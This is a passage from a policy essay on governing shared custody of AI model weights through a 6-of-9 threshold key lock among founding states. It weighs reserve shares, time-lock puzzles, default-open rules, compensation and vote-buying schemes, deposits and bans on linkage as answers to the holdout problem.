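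For AI weights, the nearest historical model is Intelsat's rule that lowered the vote requirement for some decisions after 60 days. A 6-of-9 lock might likewise require six founders for the first 60 days and five after that. If six founders were willing, the slack would then rise from zero to one, so a single founder could no longer hold out, though two allied founders still could.

The Bitcoin method cannot be applied directly to an encrypted file. A coin moves only if computers worldwide accept the payment, and they all check the date. Decrypting a file requires no such acceptance, and Shamir's method contains no clock. The number of shares required depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody can change later without a quorum. The project can, however, create a tenth share on the same curve and put it in a secure enclave programmed to count it only after 60 days. From then on, five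 founders would be enough.

The host of the enclave has the best chance of cheating. An enclave usually gets the date from outside, so a host that controls its connections might feed it a false one and shorten the wait. The enclave could be set to require time signals signed by several countries, but then the host could stop the clock by blocking the signals. The host could also delay the founders' messages. None of this would open the weights without five founders, as long as the enclave stayed secure. If the host broke into the enclave, it would gain one share, which is serious but much less so than gaining the whole key.

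A requester could cheat more simply by filing its requests early. If it asked today for every unlocking it might want next year, the 60 days would always have passed by the time it needed one. To prevent this, each request would have to name a particular model and use, and expire if the requester didn't act on it. Even so, a requester could let the first 60 days pass without negotiating seriously, because it would then need one fewer founder.

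How far the quorum should fall is a separate decision. Five of nine is the lowest quorum that prevents two opposing groups from both opening the weights. At four, the United States would need only three partners to open them. A quorum that kept falling until somebody opened the weights would eventually offer no protection against a bad request.

### A reserve share with a trustee or a timer

The project could instead give the tenth share to a neutral trustee, with instructions to release it only if the founders miss a deadline. The trustee would need five founders to open the weights, so the harm it could do by releasing its share early is limited. But it could also refuse to release the share after a missed deadline, which would make it another pivotal key-holder.

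Splitting the reserve share among three trustees in different countries, any two of whom could rebuild it, would reduce the risks of wrongful refusal and early release. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to act, the chance that at least two refuse is about 0.7%. The same calculation applies to early release. The trustees may not act independently, however, since a threat from a powerful founder could frighten all three.

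A timer would reduce the need to trust people. In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a time-lock puzzle, which hides a secret behind a long calculation that a computer must do one step at a time, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. But the delay is only an estimate. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that he expected to take 35 years, and two people working separately solved it in 2019, one of them in about two months on specialised hardware. A state trying to get the weights first would have a strong incentive to build the fastest machine it could.

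If a safety test fails on the 50th day, nobody can recall the copies of a time-lock puzzle that others are already solving. Because the delay should begin with a particular request, somebody has to keep the reserve share until that request and then make the puzzle. The project therefore still needs a trustee, although it no longer has to rely on the trustee's promise to wait.

Publishing the share by either method would reduce the number of founders needed for every later unlocking from six to five, because anyone who copied the share could use it again. To restore the requirement of six, the founders would have to renew all the shares, and at least five of the nine would have to erase their old ones. A trustee could avoid most of this problem by sending its share only into an enclave, for a single session. The trustee would first have to check what program the enclave was running, and the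 enclave would have to erase the share afterwards.

Neither a trustee nor a timer can make a host cooperate. If the pivotal founder also hosts the data centre, it can still switch off the electricity after losing its power over the key. The sanctions on Iran had a similar weakness when they returned, because there was no agreed means of monitoring them.

### Shares lodged in advance

The most direct way to reverse the default is for every founder to hand over its share at the start and keep a right to object. A request then opens the weights after a fixed notice period unless enough founders object, so a founder that does nothing has consented. The closest proposal for governments is in Tzifakis's BiEPAG article on EU accession talks. On technical subjects, a Commission recommendation would stand unless a qualified majority of governments rejected it within 90 days. The EU's rules already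 include this procedure for some cases in which a candidate country stalls or goes backwards.

Lodging the shares changes the calculation of slack, because absent founders no longer reduce it:

slack = n − m − number of objectors

In a 6-of-9 lock, four objections still block an unlocking, but the absence of three governments no longer makes each of the other six pivotal. If each founder is unwilling or unavailable 10% of the time, and half of those cases are absences, the chance that a given founder is pivotal falls from 3.3% to about 0.5%. Founders that have lost their own copies of their shares are also less of a problem, because the lodged shares still work.

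The reversal doesn't help against a holdout that can join real opponents. If three founders object because the model seems dangerous and a fourth objects in the hope of payment, the requester can open the weights by buying off the fourth, which therefore has as much power as under the ordinary rule. Requiring states to lodge objections removes only the leverage that a holdout gets from other states' absence.

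Whoever controls the lodged shares also gains a great deal of power. If all nine sit in one enclave in an American data centre, a successful attack on that enclave unlocks the weights without anyone's consent. The founders' protection against US defection would then rest on a single piece of hardware. Spreading the shares over enclaves in several countries would help, but a founder would still depend on each of those systems to enforce its objection.

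If the system treats silence as consent, the host might be able to get a request approved without breaking anything, simply by blocking the founders' objections. The enclave could wait until every founder has confirmed that it received the request, but then any founder could block the request by not confirming. No rule can fully avoid both problems, because the enclave can't distinguish a founder that chose not to reply from one whose messages were blocked. A project could reduce the risk by requiring several independent witnesses to confirm that they delivered the notice and received no objection, but the same problems would return if enough witnesses colluded or disappeared.

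Founders could cheat too, by lodging a false share and keeping the real one. The project should test each lodged share against the others before it trains anything valuable. A requester could also time its request for a holiday, an election or a week full of other requests. Small states would be most at risk, as smaller WTO delegations are when too many meetings overlap.

Each founder could instead keep its share on its own territory, in a device that would send the share after 30 days unless an official stopped it. This would protect the founders much better against a rogue host. But a founder that wanted to hold out could unplug the device and blame a fault, so the default would work only if founders were reluctant to break their word so openly.

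### Which default for which action

The choice of default depends on how much a mistake would cost and whether it could be undone. Suppose a month's wait costs the requester $0.4 billion (4% of $10 billion), and that month is long enough to detect any danger. If a new model could cause $1 trillion of damage, opening it by default is worthwhile only if the chance of that damage is below 0.04%. Nobody could establish such a low probability for a model that had never been used. If restarting a familiar model could do at most $20 billion of damage, the break-even chance is 2%, which months of trouble-free use might support.

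That suggests keeping the weights locked by default for the first release of a model, for new and riskier uses, and for any transfer of the weights to an ordinary computer. Once someone has copied the file, no later vote can lock it again. However, this default leaves a pivotal founder with its full power over the decisions worth the most money.

Opening after notice suits restarts, repairs and security updates inside an enclave, as long as the founders have already approved the model and its use and can still shut it down. Tzifakis proposes a similar division for the EU, with the reverse procedure reserved for technical checks. If a provision departs from the immediate and full application of EU law, the decision moves to a stricter procedure in which governments must actively approve it. A custody treaty would need a comparable way to stop a requester from presenting a major change to a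 model as maintenance.

An approval that is about to expire is harder to deal with. If the model must stop when the approval expires, every renewal gives a pivotal founder a new chance to hold out, but if it keeps running indefinitely, those who want it running have no reason to negotiate. The WTO's ban on e-commerce duties was set to end unless renewed, and it lapsed. India's protection for food stocks continues by default, which gives India little reason to settle. A single extension of perhaps 60 days, limited to existing uses, would leave time to bargain without making the old approval permanent. After that, the model would stop unless the founders renewed the approval.

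Opening by default also rewards a requester for stalling, since it can leave safety questions unanswered and wait for the weights to open after 90 days. The treaty could start the clock only after the requester has supplied the test results the founders asked for, but then a founder could keep asking for more. A fixed list of tests, agreed before anyone makes a request, would leave less room for both tactics. The list would not cover dangers the founders had not foreseen, so four of them should still be able to stop the clock by objecting.

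## Payments, penalties and the right to refuse

Spare shares and default rules curb holdouts by weakening every refusal, including one by a founder that has discovered a real danger. Another approach would leave founders free to refuse but stop them from profiting when they give in.

### The case for the veto

A quorum exists so that states can stop uses of the model that would harm them, and some might not join without that power. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book available on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock weigh this kind of protection against the difficulty of reaching agreement. The expected harm from being outvoted falls to zero under unanimity, but the time and effort needed to agree rise steeply near it, because each voter then has a "monopoly of an essential resource", namely consent. The best rule minimizes the total of expected harm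 and bargaining effort.

Suppose that each of nine founders would gain $1 billion from an unlocking in 90% of requests and be harmed by it in the other 10%. Each founder consents only when it would gain, independently of the others. The table shows a founder's average gain per request, in billions of dollars.

| Harm from an unwanted unlocking | 5-of-9 | 6-of-9 | 7-of-9 | 8-of-9 | 9-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
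| $1 billion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| $3 billion | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| $10 billion | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Unanimity mostly blocks useful requests when the possible harm is small, but it is the best rule when the harm is ten times the benefit. In that case, a founding state in a 6-of-9 lock loses on average and would stay out, unless the others would build the model and harm it anyway. The table leaves out the time and effort spent haggling, which make higher quorums less attractive. Even so, Buchanan and Tullock thought that people facing severe harm could rationally insist on something close to unanimity.

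A veto also need not stop every decision that harms someone, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. In Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock use compensation as a test. If bargaining took no time or effort, everyone would consent to a decision only when its gains could cover its harms.

This suggests a reply to those who defend the current veto. If unlocking the weights would harm a founder, that founder needs the power to refuse until somebody covers its loss, but it doesn't need any rent beyond that. It is hard to remove the rent without endangering the compensation.

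### Rules that sovereign states will keep to

States may also choose unanimity because nobody can force them to obey a majority. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) models states voting on joint actions that work only if every member takes part.

Suppose there are three states, and each gains 5 from an action it favours and loses 3 from one it opposes. With two supporters and one opponent, acting produces a total gain of 7, so majority rule makes sense. If each state is equally likely to be for or against, majority rule gives each state an average of 1.5 per decision, compared with about 0.6 under unanimity.

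But the outvoted state can avoid its loss of 3 by refusing to take part. It will take part only if refusing would lose it future cooperation worth at least 3. Cooperation is worth 1.5 per decision, so the state must value each future decision at two-thirds or more of the one before. If it values them less, majority rule fails. Unanimity doesn't have this problem because no state has to act against its own interest.

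Maggi and Morelli conclude that majority rule suits organisations with stable governments, frequent decisions and members that usually agree. For some organisations, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes questions and majority rule on the rest. Real organisations partly fit this pattern. According to *lit review of some international organisations*, Blake and Payton (2015) studied about 300 organisations and found unanimity more common in small and security-related ones. States might equally have insisted on unanimity in security organisations because security decisions can hurt them badly, as Buchanan and Tullock would predict.

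A 6-of-9 lock avoids part of the enforcement problem, because six shares open the weights whatever the other three founders do. But the project still needs their cooperation. In the Forethought design, if six founders opened the weights for a use that Japan thought threatened its security, Japan could cut off chip supplies or try to use the kill switches. A low quorum therefore works only as long as outvoted founders value the project more than blocking the decision.

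### Compensation fixed in advance

The simplest way to avoid haggling is to put the payments in the treaty. Each founder might receive $200 million whenever the weights are opened, whether or not it sent its share of the key. Objecting would not raise the payment, so no founder would have a reason to fake an objection. But the payment would be a windfall for most founders and too little for one that the model seriously harmed. A pivotal founder could still ask for more in private.

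Paying only the founders that object would target the money better, but it would encourage insincere objections. Maggi and Morelli point out that a supporter can vote no, collect compensation and avoid helping to compensate others. It loses only if its vote is decisive.

That risk can be small. Suppose a founder would gain $1 billion from an unlocking, and the treaty pays $500 million to anyone whose objection fails. If each of the other eight founders consents 90% of the time, a founder who objects falsely in a 6-of-9 lock collects about $480 million on average. Only 3.3% of the time does the false objection block the unlocking, for an average loss of $33 million. But if several founders reason this way, they could block the request by accident.

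A claims panel could check the harm before paying, much as the court in *Boomer* set damages for the cement plant's neighbours. But the panel would have to estimate facts that governments keep secret, such as how much a model weakens a country's defences. *Holdout Problem (Land Assembly)* describes a similar problem with compulsory purchase of land, where the official price may not cover what a home is worth to its owner.

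The same article describes a system without a panel, in which owners name the price at which they must sell and a tax on that price discourages exaggeration. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the others will override a key-holder in a given year. With a 10% tax, overstating its harm by $1 billion costs the key-holder $100 million and brings in $200 million on average, so it gains by exaggerating. With a 30% tax, it gains by understating the harm instead. Somebody therefore has to estimate the chance correctly to set the tax, and the chance also changes with the price named. Worse, a founder that fears a catastrophe may not willingly consent at any price, and this system would take away its veto.

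Neither a panel nor a declared price can make a pivotal founder hand over a share it still holds. The United States could reject the panel's figure and wait for a better one, while a small ally would probably have to accept it.

### Charging for a change in the outcome

In *Concordance among Holdouts*, Kominers and Weyl (2010) proposed a scheme in which nobody has to judge whether an objection is genuine. The buyer makes one offer for the whole property. Each seller reports how much its part is worth to it, and the sale goes ahead if the offer is at least the total of these reports. Sellers divide the money by shares fixed beforehand, so nobody gets more by holding out. A seller whose report changes the outcome pays a tax equal to the loss that change causes the other sellers.

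Suppose a requester offers $3 billion to three founders, A, B and C. All three must consent, and each is entitled to a third. B and C each report a cost of $0.6 billion.

To test whether A changes the outcome, the scheme first estimates the group's total cost from B and C alone. They hold two-thirds of the shares and their costs total $1.2 billion, which scales to $1.8 billion for the whole group. That is less than $3 billion, so the weights would open without A's influence. B and C would each receive $1 billion and gain $0.4 billion after costs. If A reports a cost high enough to block the deal, it must pay $0.8 billion, the combined gain that B and C lose.

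| A's true cost | A's result if the weights open | A's result if it blocks | Better choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | +$0.5 billion | −$0.8 billion | Consent |
| $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | −$0.8 billion | Consent |
| $2.5 billion | −$1.5 billion | −$0.8 billion | Block |

In the first row, A has no serious objection and loses by holding out. In the last, the harm is large enough for A to pay for a refusal. In the middle row, A consents to a deal that leaves it worse off, which is the scheme's drawback. Kominers and Weyl accept this because no scheme can fully protect every seller and also make every worthwhile sale. A can also be taxed for forcing a sale. If B and C each reported $1.2 billion and A pushed the deal through by reporting zero, A would owe a tax equal to their combined loss of $0.4 billion. In both cases the tax goes to an outside authority rather than to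 B and C, and when all the shares are equal, the authority cannot safely refund any of it.

Kominers and Weyl warn that the basic version is highly vulnerable to collusion. If two allied founders, A and B, both report enormous costs, the deal would still fail if either report were removed. Neither founder changes the outcome alone, so neither pays. They could block the deal this way, but they would profit only if the requester came back with a higher offer.

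States probably would not let such a scheme bind them. The scheme treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, so the United States could afford to block much more often than New Zealand. The fixed shares would also be hard to negotiate, because they should reflect each founder's expected harm rather than its equity. A founder that refused to pay the tax could also withhold its key share. Founders would therefore have to deposit both money and key shares in advance with an administrator they all trusted. Even then, a powerful founder that hosted the computers could refuse to run the model.

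### Paying only for decisive shares

A requester might try to spend less by promising a large payment only to founders whose shares prove decisive. Dal Bó (2004) shows how dangerous this can be in *Bribing Voters*, where a developer wants to build on land owned by three neighbours. All three would hate the building, but two votes are enough to approve it. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive.

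Each neighbour reasons that they will be compensated if their yes vote is decisive, and will otherwise get a penny for a yes that doesn't change the result, so all three vote yes. Because two votes would have been enough, none was decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies.

In a 6-of-9 lock, a requester could offer each founder $1 for its share, plus $1 billion if the share proved decisive. If unlocking would harm each founder by $1 billion, together they would accept $9 billion of harm in return for $9. The requester would profit even if unlocking gained it only $1 million.

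With zero slack, the method does nothing about a pivotal holdout, because all six available founders are decisive and the requester must compensate each of them. When there are spare founders, it can lower the price of consent so far that founders who suffer real harm receive nothing.

One of several defences Dal Bó suggests is to make a yes vote politically damaging to whoever casts it, whatever the outcome, so that the buyer must compensate for that damage too. Suppose every founder's parliament can see whether its government consented, and an unpopular consent does the government political damage equivalent to $50 million. Buying all nine shares then costs about $450 million.

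Keeping secret which founders supplied their key shares can work better when the decision would cause great harm. A requester that sees only whether the weights opened can't tell whose share was decisive, so it would have to promise six founders $1 billion each. An enclave could hide which shares had arrived, but it would hide this from the founders' parliaments too.

The founders could also agree to penalise anyone who sold consent. The strongest defence in Dal Bó's model lets any voter switch the decision to unanimity after seeing the offers. This would suit a key lock poorly, because it would protect the founders from a rich requester by making each of them a potential holdout.

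Even without payments for decisive shares, a requester can exploit the founders' uncertainty about one another. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024), members know their own harm but not anyone else's. Suppose each harm is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $1 billion, and a buyer needs two votes out of three. The buyer can guarantee success by paying two members $1 billion each, for a total of $2 billion. It can also guarantee success by offering all three about $0.3 billion each, for a total of about $0.9 billion. Members accept the lower offer because each thinks its own vote will probably not matter.

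The same formulas give a price of about $1.6 billion for a 6-of-9 quorum, although the average harm to the nine founders would total $4.5 billion. A treaty could forbid offers that depend on what other founders do, but these ordinary offers would still be legal. Even this narrow ban would be hard to enforce if the buyer were the United States and made its promises privately.

### Deposits

A treaty could instead make refusal expensive. Each founding state would deposit money with a neutral bank and forfeit the deposit if it refused a request without giving grounds the treaty recognised, such as a failed safety test.

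A small deposit would hardly change the bargaining. If unlocking is worth $10 billion and the pivotal founder would forfeit a $1 billion deposit by refusing, an even split of the gains from agreement still gives the founder $4.5 billion, compared with $5 billion without a deposit. The deposit would have to be $10 billion to eliminate this payment. If the requester received the forfeited money, $5 billion would be enough, but the requester would then have a reason to make requests that it expected a founder to refuse.

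Some experimental evidence suggests that a penalty tied to the refused offer can help. *Holdout Problem (Land Assembly)* reports a 2019 laboratory study by DeSantis, McCarter and Winn in which landowners who refused an offer had the taxable value of their land raised to match it. Sellers held out as often as before but asked for less, and the number of successful purchases rose by almost 60%. Such a penalty might affect governments less, because they can pass the cost on to taxpayers.

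A holdout can easily give grounds for refusing, as Hungary did for its vetoes in 2022 and India did when it blocked the investment agreement. The deposit would therefore deter few holdouts unless a panel could reject weak grounds, and panels make mistakes. If this one wrongly rejected 10% of honest objections, a founder with $5 billion at stake would face an expected penalty of $0.5 billion for an honest objection. Engineers could judge whether a model had failed an agreed test, but they would have no such standard for judging a claim that it threatened a country's independence.

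A $5 billion deposit would also burden New Zealand far more than the United States. Linking deposits to equity would correct this in principle, but the other founders would then have to confiscate part of an American stake while half the data centres were on American soil. They would be more likely to rule that the American objection was genuine than to confiscate the stake.

### Bans on linkage

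A custody treaty could forbid its founders to trade their consent for concessions on unrelated matters, as the eleven EU states want for foreign policy. The International Court of Justice issued a ruling of this kind for the United Nations in 1948, after the General Assembly asked whether the Soviet Union could lawfully refuse to admit some new members unless others were admitted with them.

The International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that a UN member could not make its consent to one state's admission depend on the admission of others. According to the summary of *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the UN Charter lists all the permitted conditions, and this is not one of them. But the ruling covered only what members said about their votes. The reasons behind a vote were "subject to no control". Four of the dissenting judges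 thought this distinction made no sense. In their view, a state consents by voting, so the question had to be about the vote (*Dissenting Opinion by Judges Basdevant, Winiarski, Sir Arnold McNair and Read*).

The ruling did not stop the Soviet Union. TIME's *United Nations Five More Nyets* describes a later meeting at which ten of the Security Council's eleven members voted to admit Japan, Libya, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, but the Soviet delegate vetoed all five. He offered to stop vetoing eight other countries, including Italy and Ireland, if the council admitted five communist states, but the council refused.

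At the end of 1955 the UN admitted sixteen countries together, according to EBSCO's *United Nations Admits Sixteen New Members*. Four of the five countries the Soviet Union had wanted were among them. Shortly before, Canada's representative had defended the package as consistent with the Charter's aim of universal membership, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Political Committee, 28th Meeting* (1955). The Soviet Union had ignored the ban for seven years, and other members then made legal arguments for a deal much like the one it had demanded.

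A ban might still have some effect on weaker states. A founder that can't state its demand openly will find it harder to win its parliament's support for the demand, and so harder to commit itself to it. But the court also allowed members to consider any factor they could reasonably and in good faith connect with the permitted conditions. Under a similar rule, a founder could present a demand for chips as a safety concern.

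### Repeated dealings

Founders that expect to work together for years can punish a holdout without a court or a deposit, by cutting off its access to the model. Suppose a pivotal founder could extract $2 billion today but would then lose access worth $300 million a year. If it values each year's access at 90% of the previous year's, future access is worth $2.7 billion and it does better to consent. At 80%, perhaps because its government expects to lose the next election, future access is worth only $1.2 billion and it does better to hold out.

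The threat of retaliation works best against states that will make requests of their own, because their partners can hold out in return. Frequent requests make future cooperation worth more, but they also give every founder more chances to be pivotal.

Each partner judges for itself whether a refusal was genuine, and it may judge wrongly or not care. The United States cut Yemen's aid after Yemen declined to support force against Iraq, and a sincere objection would not have protected it. If small founding states expect the same treatment, they may send their key shares even when they think a use is dangerous. Repeated dealings would then discourage the refusals that shared custody is meant to allow.

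Maggi and Morelli suggest expulsion as a more believable punishment than ending all cooperation, because the remaining members lose little by carrying it out. The threat is plausible against one of the smaller partners, provided the others no longer need its key share, but much less plausible against the United States, because the partners could lose half the project's data centres by expelling it.
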